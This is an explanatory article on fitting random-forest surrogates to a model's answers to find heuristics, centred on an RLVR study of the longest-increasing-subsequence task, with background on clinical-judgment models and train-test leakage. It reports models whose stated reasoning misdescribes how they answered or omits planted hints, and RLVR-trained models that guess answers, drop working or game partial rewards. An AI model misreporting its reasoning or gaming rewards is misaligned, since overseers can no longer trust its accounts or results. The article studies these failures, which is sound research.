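# Regressing a model's outputs on interpretable features to find which heuristics it follows

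## What does it mean to regress a model's answers on features?

To regress a model's answers on features, a researcher collects the model's answers to many problems, describes each problem by a set of quantities that a person can understand, and fits a second, simpler model that predicts the answers from those quantities. If the predictions are accurate on problems left out of the fitting, the answers probably depend on those quantities or on something correlated with them. Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, applied the method to language models they had trained by reinforcement learning on lists of numbers, and took a good fit as a sign that the models followed heuristics, rules that often give the right answer but are not guaranteed to. The method needs only inputs and outputs, so it works just as well on a risk score or a human expert.

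Researchers regress a model's answers on features because a correct answer doesn't show how the model reached it. Suppose the task is to pay an amount with as few coins as possible. A greedy rule picks the largest coin that doesn't exceed the remaining amount, subtracts it, and repeats. This rule always finds the minimum with coins of 1, 5 and 10, but it can fail with coins of 1, 3 and 4. For an amount of 6, it picks 4, 1 and 1, when two 3s would do. On a test that uses only coins of 1, 5 and 10, a model that follows the greedy rule and a model that searches every combination both score 100%.

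Language models often write out their reasoning, but what they write is clearly not a dependable record of how they reach their answers. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence of this. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, researchers who traced its internal activity found features that work like a lookup table ("something near 36 plus something near 60") alongside features that do the calculation. Asked how it got the answer, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. In other experiments, researchers planted a suggested answer in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%, though Barez and colleagues concede that such tests can overstate the problem. A model may also miscalculate a hypotenuse as 16, then use the correct 13 a few lines later without comment.

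A model's answer can depend on something quite mundane, such as the name of a variable. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the language model Gemma-3-27B explained a short program containing a function called randomNum, with parameters named max and min. The call randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 attempts, typically giving 2 to 9, as the parameter names suggest. When the parameters were renamed a and b, it made the error in only 1 of 30. Karvonen and colleagues found this cue by editing the prompt. Regression can be used to test dozens of candidate cues at once on answers the model has already given.

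### The procedure

1. Collect outputs. The researcher gives the model many instances, an instance being one problem, such as one amount together with one set of coins. Language models usually sample their answers with some randomness, so an instance may have many runs, each a separate answer.
2. Compute features. These come from the input alone, never from the model's response. For the coin task they might include the amount, the largest coin, the number of different coins, and the number of coins the greedy rule would use. That last feature is a heuristic's own answer, entered as a predictor.
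3. Fit a surrogate, the simpler model that imitates the outputs, on some of the instances.
4. Have the surrogate predict the model's answers on the remaining instances, and compare.
5. Read the fit. If the features predict the answers well, the researcher infers that the model follows heuristics built on them.

Only the last step is an inference about how the model works. The earlier steps produce a score, and what it measures depends on the surrogate and the scoring formula.

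### Regression trees and random forests

A regression tree predicts a number through yes-or-no tests that each compare one feature with a threshold. Suppose the training data hold four instances with amounts of 6, 9, 31 and 34, and the model answered 2, 3, 7 and 8 coins. Before any split, the best single guess is the mean, 5, and the squared errors sum to 9 + 4 + 4 + 9 = 26. Splitting at "amount ≤ 20" gives two groups with means of 2.5 and 7.5, which lowers the total squared error to 1. The fitting algorithm tries every feature and threshold, keeps the split that lowers the error most, and repeats the search inside each group until a stopping rule ends it. For a new instance, the tree applies the tests until the instance reaches a final group, then predicts that group's mean.

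Trees suit this work because they can fit answers that don't change in a straight line with a feature, and because a feature can matter in one branch and not in another. However, a deep tree can memorise its training data, and changing a few cases can rearrange it. A random forest reduces these problems by growing hundreds of trees and averaging their predictions, so that errors peculiar to single trees partly cancel. Each tree is grown on a random resample of the training cases, usually with a random subset of the features available at each split. A forest still cannot predict an answer larger than any in its training data, because it only averages outputs from that data.

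### R² and mean absolute error

The usual score is R², which compares the surrogate with the laziest possible predictor:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the surrogate) / (squared error of always guessing the mean)

Suppose the model answered 3, 4, 5 and 8 on four unseen instances. Always guessing the mean, 5, gives a squared error of 4 + 1 + 0 + 9 = 14. A surrogate that predicts 3, 5, 5 and 7 has a squared error of 2, so R² = 1 − 2/14, or about 0.86. A surrogate that predicts 6, 6, 4 and 5 has a squared error of 23, so R² = 1 − 23/14, or about −0.64.

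So R² can be negative, despite its name, whenever the surrogate does worse than the constant guess. The mean in the formula is the mean of the test answers, which the surrogate never saw, so a surrogate without useful features tends to score slightly below zero. Alam and Rastogi report an R² of −0.002 for their language model before reinforcement learning, which means that their features predicted none of the variation in its answers.

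Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between prediction and output, in the units of the answer. It is 0.5 coins for the good surrogate above and 2.25 for the bad one. MAE and R² can disagree. If the model had answered 5, 5, 5 and 6, and the surrogate had predicted 5, 5, 6 and 6, the MAE would be only 0.25, but R² would be −0.33 because the error is large relative to the small variation in the answers. A low MAE alone may only mean that the model gives nearly the same answer every time.

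### Output, correct answer and success

The same features and forest can predict three different things, which are easy to confuse. Suppose the model answers 3 in the coin example, where the coins are 1, 3 and 4 and the amount is 6.

| What the forest predicts | Value here | What a good fit suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | 3 | The model's answers depend on the features or their correlates |
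| The correct answer | 2 | The features suffice to answer the problems in this dataset |
| Whether the model was right | No | The features mark where the model fails |

Only a forest that predicts the output belongs to the method described here.

Predicting the correct answers from features "audits the data, not a model," as Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) put it in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*. They trained a random forest to answer VSI-Bench, a set of questions about spaces shown in videos, without access to the videos. It used features of the questions and statistics of the correct answers to other questions, and it scored 43.0%, against 34.0% for a baseline built on the most frequent answers. For questions about an object's size, nearly all of its predictive power came from the average size of that kind of object, since objects such as dishwashers vary little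 in size. To find out whether a video model would learn such regularities, they needed a separate experiment. They trained one on 10,000 similar questions, and its score without the video rose by 18.8 points, almost as much as the 20.4-point rise with the video.

Predicting success is useful for deciding when to trust a model. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) scored 16,108 questions on 19 readable scales, such as how much logical reasoning a question demands and how hard it is to guess. For each of 15 language models, a random forest then used those scores to predict which questions the model would get right. AUROC is the probability that the forest ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is chance. The average AUROC, weighted towards the more accurate models, was 0.84, and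 0.75 on benchmarks left out of the training data. Those are good forecasts, but they reveal little about how a model reaches its answers. A model that applies a sound procedure and slips more often on long problems is just as predictable as one that follows a crude rule. The forecasts also don't distinguish one wrong answer from another, and the particular wrong answer is often the best clue to the rule behind it.

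### Models of human judges

Psychologists were doing this with people by 1960. *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (Hoffman, 1960) proposed describing how clinicians combine information about a patient by restricting that information to a fixed set of numbers and regressing the clinician's judgments on them. The simplest version is a weighted sum of the numbers. Two of Hoffman's judges rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine scores each. For one judge, the weighted sum correlated .948 with the ratings, an R² of about .90, and the correlation was still .937 on profiles kept out of the fit. When the same judge rated the same people again some days later, the two sets of ratings correlated only .876, so the formula predicted the judge's ratings better than the judge's own second attempt did.

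Hoffman warned that even when a formula predicts a judge's ratings perfectly, "one cannot conclude that the mental process has been 'discovered'". In his example, √(X² + Y² + 2XY) predicts the ratings from two cues, X and Y. X + Y then predicts them equally well, because the two expressions are equal for positive sums. They describe different calculations, but no set of ratings could be evidence for one over the other. Hoffman called regression formulas "paramorphic" because they can reproduce a judgment without reproducing the process behind it. The term comes from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite are both calcium carbonate but differ in crystal structure, and mineralogists call one a paramorph of the other.

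Hoffman's paper also contains an early counterpart to the problem with written reasoning. One psychologist gave a detailed account of how he judged sociability from eight personality scores: he looked for patterns, considered certain scores in pairs, and mostly ignored values near the average. A model built to that description correlated .88 with his actual ratings, while a plain weighted sum correlated .91. The comparison shows that the stated rules, as the researchers turned them into formulas, added nothing to the prediction. By Hoffman's own argument, it cannot establish that the psychologist was only adding up scores, though Hoffman does suggest that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are.

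Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, asked whether a model of a judge could replace the judge. He used data from 29 clinical psychologists who had each rated how psychotic 861 psychiatric patients were, using the patients' profiles on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, he regressed the ratings on 11 scores from the profile, without using the patients' actual diagnoses, then compared both the ratings and the model's predictions with those diagnoses. On average, the psychologists' ratings correlated .28 with the diagnoses, and the models' predictions correlated .31. For 86% of the psychologists, the model was more accurate than the psychologist's own ratings, and the figure was the same when Goldberg fitted the models on half of the patients and tested them on the other half.

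The small gain comes from removing inconsistency. People get tired or distracted, and rate the same profile differently on different days. The regression keeps only what a weighted sum of the scores can express, so it drops this inconsistency but also any sound use of patterns among the scores. Goldberg used the lens model equation to work out when this should help. The equation splits a judge's accuracy into a part that a weighted sum of the scores captures and a part that it misses. Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists also removes most of the inconsistency, and the model then had no advantage. The averaged ratings correlated .35 with the diagnoses, and a model of them correlated .33.

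A weighted sum can fit well even when the underlying rule has a different form. Goldberg cites a 1961 experiment by Yntema and Torgerson in which people learned to judge figures by size, shape and colour. The experimenters deliberately made the correct values depend on combinations of the cues, which no weighted sum can fully express. After training, one subject's judgments correlated .84 with the correct values, and a weighted sum fitted to those judgments correlated .89. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* later presented evidence that even weighted sums with equal weights predict numerical outcomes better than clinical intuition does. These results are a reason to treat Hoffman's warning as a practical matter as well as a logical one.

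### Surrogates in machine learning

Machine learning researchers arrived at the same construction while trying to make models smaller and faster. Henckaerts, Antonio and Côté (2020), in *When stakes are high*, relate surrogates to model compression and distillation, in which a small, fast model learns from the predictions of a large, slow one in order to replace it. Later researchers used the same method to explain models, and chose the small model because it was readable rather than fast. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, give the standard definition. The original model f learns from inputs and their true labels, while the surrogate learns from inputs and f's outputs. The surrogate's score, called fidelity, measures how closely it agrees with f, not with the truth. A global surrogate is meant to approximate f everywhere, while a local one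 approximates it only near a single input, where a much simpler model may be enough.

A simple model can have high fidelity to a complex one, meaning it closely matches the complex model's predictions, even when those predictions are inaccurate. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, distilled complex models into single decision trees. One complex model, a random forest, predicted students' grades with a mean squared error of 4.47. The tree extracted from it matched the forest's predictions with a mean squared error of only 0.40.

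They interpret such results more boldly than Hoffman does. They write that if the tree approximates the model well, "then it mirrors the computation performed by the blackbox model". Their own stability test makes that hard to accept. They extracted ten trees from the same model and counted how often corresponding nodes tested the same feature at the same threshold. The share was 52% with 2,000 sampled inputs for each estimate and 67% with 20,000. Trees that differ at a third of their nodes cannot all mirror one computation, although the method was far more stable than the older one they compared it with, which reached 25% at best.

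In that line of work, the surrogate is the explanation, because one reads the tree to learn what the model does. Alam and Rastogi use a random forest as the surrogate, which is the kind of model Bastani and colleagues set out to explain. Nobody can read hundreds of trees, so the part of Alam and Rastogi's version that a person can understand is the list of input features. The evidence about the model is the forest's R², which applies to the list as a whole, regardless of which features the forest used.

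## What did the longest-increasing-subsequence study do and find?

In a study presented at NeurIPS 2025, Alam and Rastogi examined whether reinforcement learning teaches a language model to solve mathematical problems or only makes it better at producing the right answer. To tell these apart, they chose two problems where a program can check both the final number and the choices behind it. They applied the regression to one of them, the longest increasing subsequence.

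### The task

A subsequence is what is left of a list after deleting some of its numbers without reordering the rest. The task is to find the longest subsequence in which every number is larger than the one before it. One of the study's example prompts uses the list 797, 476, 335, 452, 606. Its longest increasing subsequence is 335, 452, 606, so the correct length is 3. Those three numbers are next to each other in the list, but they don't have to be. If the list were 335, 797, 452, 476, 606, the longest increasing subsequence would be 335, 452, 476, 606, which skips 797.

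An exact method goes through the list from left to right. For each number, it records the length of the longest increasing subsequence that ends there, which is one more than the greatest length recorded for any earlier, smaller number. In the example, 797, 476 and 335 each get 1, because no smaller number comes before them. Then 452 gets 2, because it can follow 335, and 606 gets 3, because it can follow 452. The greatest length recorded is the answer. The prompt included a hint describing this method.

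Alam and Rastogi presented each list as a table with numbered rows and asked for the rows that make up the subsequence and for its length. For the example, the correct response is rows 3, 4 and 5, and a length of 3. They generated lists of 5 to 16 random whole numbers between 1 and 1,000, and kept only those with exactly one longest increasing subsequence. The list 2, 1, 3 would be excluded, because 2, 3 and 1, 3 are equally long. Since only one set of rows is correct, a program can mark the rows as strictly as the length.

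The length of the longest increasing subsequence is much easier to guess than its rows. Five different numbers can come in 120 orders, and in 61 of them the longest increasing subsequence has length 3. Before the uniqueness filter, always answering 3 for a list of five would therefore be right about half the time. Guessing the rows would still require picking the right set from ten possible sets of three.

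### The training

Alam and Rastogi trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an Alibaba language model with about seven billion parameters, using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, the model writes several responses to a problem, a program scores each response by checking its answer, and the training algorithm makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The program doesn't check the reasoning, so a lucky guess scores as high as a correct derivation.

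Four versions of the reward produced four trained models:

- The answer-only reward depended on the length alone.
- The exact-sequence reward required the full list of rows to be correct.
- The prefix reward gave partial credit for a list of rows that began correctly.
- The answer-plus-format reward added a reward for following a set format to the reward for the length.

They then tested each trained model and the base model 256 times on each of 428 instances, which gave 109,568 answers per model. With this many runs, they could plot how accuracy changed with the number of samples. They also used the answers for the regression, whose target was the length the model gave.

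### The features

Alam and Rastogi computed more than thirty features for each list from its numbers alone and grouped them into five families. The table shows some features from each family, with their values for the list 797, 476, 335, 452, 606.

| Family | Features | Values in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Scale and spread | Length of the list; smallest and largest number; range; mean; median | 5; 335 and 797; 462; 533.2; 476 |
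| Order of neighbours | Share of steps that rise; share that fall; how often the direction changes | 2 of 4; 2 of 4; 1 of 3 |
| Order of all pairs | Share of pairs that rise; share that fall; the difference | 4 of 10; 6 of 10; −0.2 |
| Runs and structure | Longest rising run; longest falling run; record highs; record lows | 3; 3; 1; 3 |
| Approximate solutions | Greedy length; greedy length of the reversed list; patience-sorting tails; 2√n | 1; 2; 335, 452, 606; about 4.5 |

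The features in the first family don't depend on the order of the numbers, so they are the same for the example and any rearrangement of it. They can still help predict a model's answers, mainly through the length of the list. Longer lists tend to contain longer increasing subsequences, and if a model simply gave bigger answers for longer lists, length alone would partly predict its answers.

The second family compares each number with the next. The example falls by 321 and 141, then rises by 117 and 154. The third family compares every number with every later one. Four of the ten pairs rise: 476 to 606, 335 to 452, 335 to 606, and 452 to 606. The other six fall. The share that rise minus the share that fall is −0.2, on a scale from −1 for a fully decreasing list to 1 for a fully increasing one.

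The fourth family counts patterns a person might notice when glancing down the column. A run is an unbroken stretch of numbers that all rise or all fall. The longest rising run in the example is 335, 452, 606, and its length, 3, is the correct answer. In the rearranged list above, the longest rising run is 452, 476, 606, so its length is still 3, but the correct answer is 4. A record high is a number larger than every number before it, and the first number always counts as one. The example has only one record high because it starts with its largest number.

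Each feature in the last family is an estimate of the answer. The greedy rule starts with the first number and adds each later number that is larger than the last one it added. The resulting length equals the number of record highs, so the same quantity appears in two families. In the example, the rule gives a length of 1, because nothing after 797 is larger. Applied to the reversed list, 606, 452, 335, 476, 797, it takes 606 and then 797, for a length of 2. Those two numbers are in decreasing order in the original list, so the reversed count is the length of a decreasing subsequence. This count may help predict a model's answers, but computing it would be a strange rule for a model to follow.

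Patience sorting is an exact method that keeps a row of numbers called tails. Each new number replaces the first tail that is at least as large, or goes on the end if there is none. In the example, 797 is the first tail, 476 replaces it, and 335 replaces 476. Then 452 and 606 go on the end, which leaves 335, 452, 606. The tails aren't always a valid subsequence. If the next number were 340, it would replace 452 and leave 335, 340, 606, although 340 comes after 606 in the list. However, the number of tails always equals the correct length. Whether a correct solver would also fit well therefore depends partly on what the forest can learn from the tails.

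The last feature, 2√n, is approximately the average length of the longest increasing subsequence in a long random list of n numbers. It is a poor estimate for short lists. With five numbers it gives about 4.5, while the average over all 120 orders is about 2.8. It also gives a random forest no information beyond the length of the list, because any threshold on 2√n corresponds to a threshold on n.

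### The forest and its fit

Alam and Rastogi fitted random forests of 800 trees to the models' answers. They trained on about 321 of the 428 instances and held out the other 25%, about 107, for testing. They kept all the runs of an instance on the same side of the split so that no list was used for both training and testing.

They also required each final group of a tree to contain at least two training cases, but this has almost no effect here. All 256 runs of an instance have identical features, so no test can separate them, and even a final group with only one list nearly always contains many cases. A tree can therefore still give a training list a group of its own. The forest was trained on only about 321 different lists, though it may have learned from more than 80,000 answers.

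The results on the held-out instances were as follows.

| Model | R² | MAE |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, before RLVR | −0.002 | 2.745 |
| Answer-only reward | 0.741 | 0.269 |
| Exact-sequence reward | 0.781 | 0.289 |
| Prefix reward | 0.841 | 0.227 |
| Answer plus format | 0.867 | 0.209 |

The features account for 74% to 87% of the variance in the trained models' answers, but none in the base model's. This may be partly because a base model's runs vary more than a trained model's. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) compared the closely related Qwen2.5-7B with a version trained by RLVR, using 256 runs on each of 200 school mathematics problems. The base model wrote an average of 148.5 distinct solutions per problem, compared with 22.0 for the trained model.

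The forest's predictions are also close to the trained models' answers in absolute terms. Under the answer-plus-format reward, they missed the model's answer by 0.209 on average, so at most 42% of them can have missed by half a unit or more. At least 58% would therefore match the model's answer exactly when rounded to a whole number, and the true share could be much higher.

The exact-sequence model has a higher R² than the answer-only model (0.781 against 0.741), but its MAE is also higher. This could be because its answers vary more across the test instances, which would allow larger errors for the same R². However, a gap of 0.04 from a single split with about 107 test lists doesn't support much interpretation. The gap between the base model and any of the trained ones is far too large to be noise from the split.

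Alam and Rastogi conclude that RLVR "amplifies systematic heuristics aligned with task structure". They think the training improved the answers without ensuring better reasoning. They add that their features are not exhaustive. That caveat mostly covers the case where a model follows a cue that no feature captures, which would make the forest's fit too low. It doesn't address the possibility that the features are rich enough to predict the answers of a model that solved the problem properly.

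The two rewards that depended on the rows produced models with a higher R² than the answer-only reward did. This is hard to explain if a higher R² means more reliance on heuristics, since guessing works much better for a length than for a set of rows. R² may partly measure how consistently a model's answers follow the list, whatever method produces them.

The results table doesn't rank the features, although other work with the same type of surrogate tries to. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) fitted a forest of 100 trees to the scores that a language model called DeBERTa gave to pieces of writing. It then ranked the features using SHAP, which divides each of the forest's predictions into contributions from individual features. The paper treats this ranking mainly as an explanation of the forest. How far it also applies to DeBERTa depends on how well the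 forest reproduces DeBERTa's scores.

### Other evidence of shortcuts

Besides running the regression, Alam and Rastogi compare the two parts of each response, and this comparison gives their most direct evidence. When rewards were based on the length, the models got better at giving the correct length but remained weak at giving the exact rows. A model that had found the subsequence could have listed its rows, so a correct length with the wrong rows suggests that the model reached the length some other way.

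This is good evidence that getting the length right overstates what the models can do, but weaker evidence that they guessed. Patience sorting finds the length without tracking which rows produced it. To recover the rows, a solver has to store a link from each number to the one before it in the subsequence, then trace the links backwards at the end. A model could therefore work out the length by an exact method and still fail to list the rows, especially when its reward didn't depend on them. Copying mistakes would also make the listed rows wrong without changing the length.

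Alam and Rastogi tested the models with and without a description of the exact method and found no significant difference in accuracy. A model that could carry out the method but didn't use it unprompted should have improved with the description. The result is compatible with a model that couldn't carry out the method reliably, or that ignored the instructions. It is also compatible with a model that already used the method, though the weak row accuracy makes that less likely.

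Under the answer-only reward, the model's responses quickly became shorter during training, as one would expect if written working didn't help it earn the reward. *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026) reports the same pattern, which it calls "reasoning collapse", in models trained to label text on matters of judgment. Their average response length fell sharply after about 70 training steps, because guessing the label directly earned at least as much reward as reasoning first. A model can do some calculation without writing it down, but it has far less room to apply an exact method to 16 numbers if it writes almost nothing before the answer.

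The format reward kept responses about as long as the base model's, but the extra text doesn't seem to have contained much calculation. Nearly all of these responses included Python code, compared with 35.1% of the base model's. The model couldn't run the code, so it would have had to work through the steps in writing to use it. Alam and Rastogi found that it gave an answer without doing this. They relate this to earlier work by Shao and colleagues, who found that RLVR can strengthen habits in Qwen models that have little to do with solving the problem.

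The answer-only and answer-plus-format models ended up with similar accuracy on both the length and the rows. Alam and Rastogi infer from this that the two models relied on comparable heuristics and differed only in writing style. The regression doesn't clearly support that, because the fit was 0.741 for the answer-only model and 0.867 for the answer-plus-format model. Randomness in the wording doesn't explain the difference. The answer-plus-format model kept a higher entropy during training, meaning its next word was less predictable, yet its answers were easier to predict from the features. The two models could still have shared a rule and reached the same numbers through different wording, but then something else must have made the answer-only model's numbers harder to predict, and the study doesn't identify it.

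The other problem was activity scheduling, in which the model gets a table of start and finish times and must choose as many activities as possible without any overlap. An exact solution is to sort the activities by finish time, then go down the list and take each one that starts no earlier than the last chosen one ends. Trained models often began by presenting a "sorted" list, but the order was completely right only about 2% of the time. Alam and Rastogi counted a list as wrong if even one activity was misplaced or if their program couldn't extract the list from the response. Even allowing for this strict scoring, the list was rarely the first step of a correct solution. They then tried rewarding the sorting directly, and accuracy on the task fell to nearly zero because the model only printed the sorted activities, including those that overlapped. The model recovered if they switched to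 the answer-only reward after 10 training steps, but if they switched after 30, it no longer improved, even on the training problems.

### One small model

The regression covers one task, one range of list lengths and one base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. That model dates from 2024, was small even then, and is far less capable than current models. An appendix repeats some of the accuracy curves, but not the regression, with Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model of similar size. The finding by Shao and colleagues concerned Qwen models in particular, so the fit could partly reflect how that family responds to RLVR.

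As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication of the regression or a direct reply to it. Other researchers still debate the broader claim that RLVR strengthens what a model already does without teaching it new ways to reason. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports a similar claim. It concludes that RLVR improves behaviour by changing which outputs a model produces, and leaves the model's internal representation of arithmetic errors largely unchanged.

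*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that strengthening existing skills can be enough to produce new abilities. The chance of completing a chain of reasoning shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. If a model gets each step right 80% of the time, it completes ten steps without a mistake about 11% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds about 60% of the time. Training that only made single steps more reliable could therefore let a model solve problems it almost never solved before.

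The same arithmetic suggests why the subsequence task might push a small model towards guessing. For a list of 16 numbers, the exact method in the hint can require 120 comparisons. A model that gets each one right 99% of the time would get all 120 right only about 30% of the time. If a rough estimate of the length is right more often than that, RLVR will favour the estimate.

An experiment with the same family of models fits this explanation. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes to calculate probabilities in networks of ten linked yes-or-no variables. The model has to sum over the possible values of variables that the question doesn't ask about. It can write out one large sum or remove one or two variables at a time, which leaves less room for error. After RLVR, the models with 7 and 32 billion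 parameters used the step-by-step method more often and made fewer errors in their derivations. The 3-billion-parameter model stopped showing its work and often just stated an answer.

Lu and colleagues suggest this happened because the smallest model had rarely succeeded at a full calculation before training, so the calculation seldom earned a reward. Alam and Rastogi used the same 7-billion-parameter model as Lu and colleagues. That model improved its method on one task and, if Alam and Rastogi are right, learned shortcuts on the other. So the result on subsequences probably depends on how often the model could already carry out the exact method, and can't be a general fact about RLVR or even about this model.

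The same model can also switch methods within one kind of task. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the code of a function that turns one string of digits into another, along with an output, and asked it to find two inputs that would produce that output. The model could work backwards through the function, which the paper calls derivation, or try one complete input after another, which it calls enumeration. Another language model classified the responses by method. On functions of similar difficulty that weren't in the training data, the trained model used derivation 85% of the time and was about 90% accurate. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that RLVR teaches such a model only heuristics.

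Derivation's share fell below 50% on three of the four harder test sets, and most failures were responses that kept listing candidates until they reached the length limit. Accuracy was 6% on functions whose inputs and outputs differ in length. Pang and Wang improved the results by mixing in training problems with only one possible solution, where working backwards involves less uncertainty. This almost doubled the use of derivation on the harder problems.

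If models trained on subsequences behave similarly, a single R² could miss a change of method. A model might use an exact method for lists of five or six numbers but estimate the subsequence's length for lists of fifteen, and the forest would be fitted to a mixture of the two. Reporting the fit separately for short and long lists would be a simple first check, although the fit could also differ because the answers vary more in one group than in the other.

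## How must the data be split so that the fit is not inflated?

All runs of an instance have to go together into either the forest's training data or its test data. Otherwise, the forest can predict a test answer from other answers the model gave to the same list, and the fit will be high even if the features don't predict answers on new lists. Alam and Rastogi kept the runs together, which avoids the crudest form of this leak, though subtler forms are possible. Keeping runs together also leaves much less evidence than you would expect from the number of answers.

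### How the leak works

The feature values that all runs of an instance share also identify the instance. Among 428 random lists of numbers between 1 and 1,000, two lists will rarely have the same smallest number, largest number and mean. If a researcher splits the answers at random, a list with 256 runs will almost certainly have runs in both the training and test sets. A tree can then isolate that list with a few thresholds and predict the average of its training answers, even if the model's answers have nothing to do with the mean or the extremes.

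Suppose a model answers two lists four times each, and the only feature is the mean.

| List | Mean | Model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| A: 797, 476, 335, 452, 606 | 533.2 | 3, 3, 3, 2 |
| B: 120, 640, 210, 880, 305, 415 | 428.3 | 5, 5, 4, 5 |

The mean ignores the order of the numbers, so it is a poor guide to the longest increasing subsequence. Suppose a random split puts the first two answers to each list in the training set. The tree splits at a mean of about 481 and predicts 3 above that and 5 below. The test answers are 3 and 2 for list A, and 4 and 5 for list B. The total squared error is 2, compared with 5 for always guessing the test mean, so R² is 0.6.

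A grouped split puts all of A in training and all of B in testing. The training data then contains only one value of the mean, so the tree predicts A's average answer, 2.75, for everything. Its average error rises from 0.5 to 2, and R² falls to about −21. R² is this low because the answers to a single list barely vary. With hundreds of lists, R² for a useless feature would be near zero.

The leak inflates the fit most for models that answer consistently. Looking up a model's other answers to the same list predicts a held-out answer perfectly if the model always gives the same one, but helps little if its answers are scattered. Variation between runs also limits the fit under a proper split. Reinforcement learning tends to make answers more consistent, so a random split could produce a high R² for the trained models and a low one for the base model even if none of them follows a heuristic.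 Alam and Rastogi reported this pattern, so their conclusion depends heavily on the split.

### The size of the leak

A case from shipping shows how large the leak can be. *Methodological Pitfalls in Predicting Ship Turnaround Time at Brazilian Ports* (Pacheco, Martins et al., 2026) audited two studies that predicted how long ships stay in port. One had reported an R² of 0.829 with a random forest. Its data had a row for each load of cargo, so one visit by a ship, called a berthing, could fill hundreds of rows. The 2,074 berthings produced 153,331 rows, and in all but one berthing the length of stay was the same on every row. The study split the rows at random. When Pacheco and colleagues reproduced the split, 97% of the berthings in the test data also had rows in the training data.

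They then fitted the same kind of forest on 25 random splits of each type. The average R² was 0.821 when they split by row and 0.204 when they split by berthing. They also tried a lookup table that returned the average stay recorded for the same port, berth and date. Its R² was 0.995 with the row split and about zero with the berthing split. The forest didn't have the dates, so it could only partly identify a berthing. Features of a list of numbers identify the list almost completely, which would make the leak easier to exploit, although a language model's answers, unlike a ship's recorded stay, vary between runs.

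The amount of inflation varies, so a score can't be corrected by subtracting a standard amount. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, a 2026 paper on detecting hallucinations, a random split put questions about the same scientist on both sides, but keeping them together lowered one method's AUROC only from .917 to .908. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026) compared methods for sorting purchases into categories and found that, on one dataset, the leak added 8.6 percentage points to the accuracy of a method that copies the label of the most similar training item, but only 3.4 points to that of a fine-tuned language model. A random forest with small final groups also exploits repeated cases well, and Pacheco and colleagues found that its score fell more than a linear model's when they corrected the split.

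Leakage between training and test data can also lower a score. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) corrected earlier experiments that tried to predict, from a language model's internal activity, which of two replies a person had preferred. When both replies in a pair were kept on the same side of the split, one classifier's accuracy fell from 84.5% to 61.5%. The accuracy of another, which judged one reply at a time, rose from 21.75% to 54.9%. This second classifier had probably scored so far below chance because a test reply's partner could be in the training data. The partner came from the same conversation but had the opposite label, so the similarity between the two replies favoured the wrong label. *The Neighbour's Label* (2026) likewise found that putting parts of the same dialogue in both training and test data raised a classifier's overall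 score on one collection and lowered it on two others.

### What counts as the same problem

Alam and Rastogi grouped the runs by an index number that identifies each instance. This works if every index number belongs to a different list. However, half of their 2,000 instances included the hint about the exact method, and they don't say whether the hinted and unhinted prompts used the same lists. Their description fits 2,000 separate lists better, but doesn't rule out 1,000 lists that each appear twice. Both of their test sets have an even number of instances (428 and 462), as they would if every list appeared twice, but there is a one in four chance of this happening anyway.

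If the lists did appear twice, the leak would return. About three in four test prompts would have identical features to a prompt in the forest's training data, and the answers would probably be similar too, because the hint made no significant difference to accuracy. Counting the distinct lists among the 428 would show whether they repeat. The safest approach is to group prompts by their list of numbers, then check in code that no list appears in both the training and test sets.

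Problems can also share a source without being identical. Brown and colleagues encountered this when they predicted the correct answers to visual benchmark questions without the images or videos, a procedure they call the Test-set Stress-Test. They divide a benchmark's questions into five parts, called folds, train a model on the text of four, and test it on the fifth. They repeat this until every question has a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on it.

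Besides their random forest, Brown and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Qwen2-7B in this way. Fine-tuning raised its score by 17.9 points on the video questions of VSI-Bench and by 13.1 points on the image questions of CV-Bench. It learned little on MMMU, a benchmark that depends more on knowledge. The test also scores how easily each question can be answered without the image or video, which can help designers decide which questions to remove. In a pilot with hand-set filters, Brown and colleagues removed 54% of VSI-Bench's questions. A fine-tuned video model's score without the video fell from 44.7% to 32.0%, and its advantage from seeing the video grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the advantage at 12.4 points.

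Brown and colleagues' random folds separated questions but not scenes, so VSI-Bench questions about the same scene could land in different folds. If the forest learns from one question that the clock appears before the bed, it has part of the answer to another question about the order of objects in that video. When Brown and colleagues kept each scene in one fold, the forest's score fell from 43.0 to 38.8, mostly because of questions about the order in which objects appear. This removed almost half of the forest's lead over the baseline built on frequent answers.

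Patterns that hold across scenes, such as the typical size of a dishwasher, remained useful. On CV-Bench, grouping by image barely lowered the score, from 56.1 to 55.7. Some of that benchmark's patterns don't depend on the image. In questions about depth, for example, "keyboard" was the correct answer whenever it was an option. Grouping by scene also reduced the language model's gain on VSI-Bench only slightly, from 17.9 to 17.0 points.

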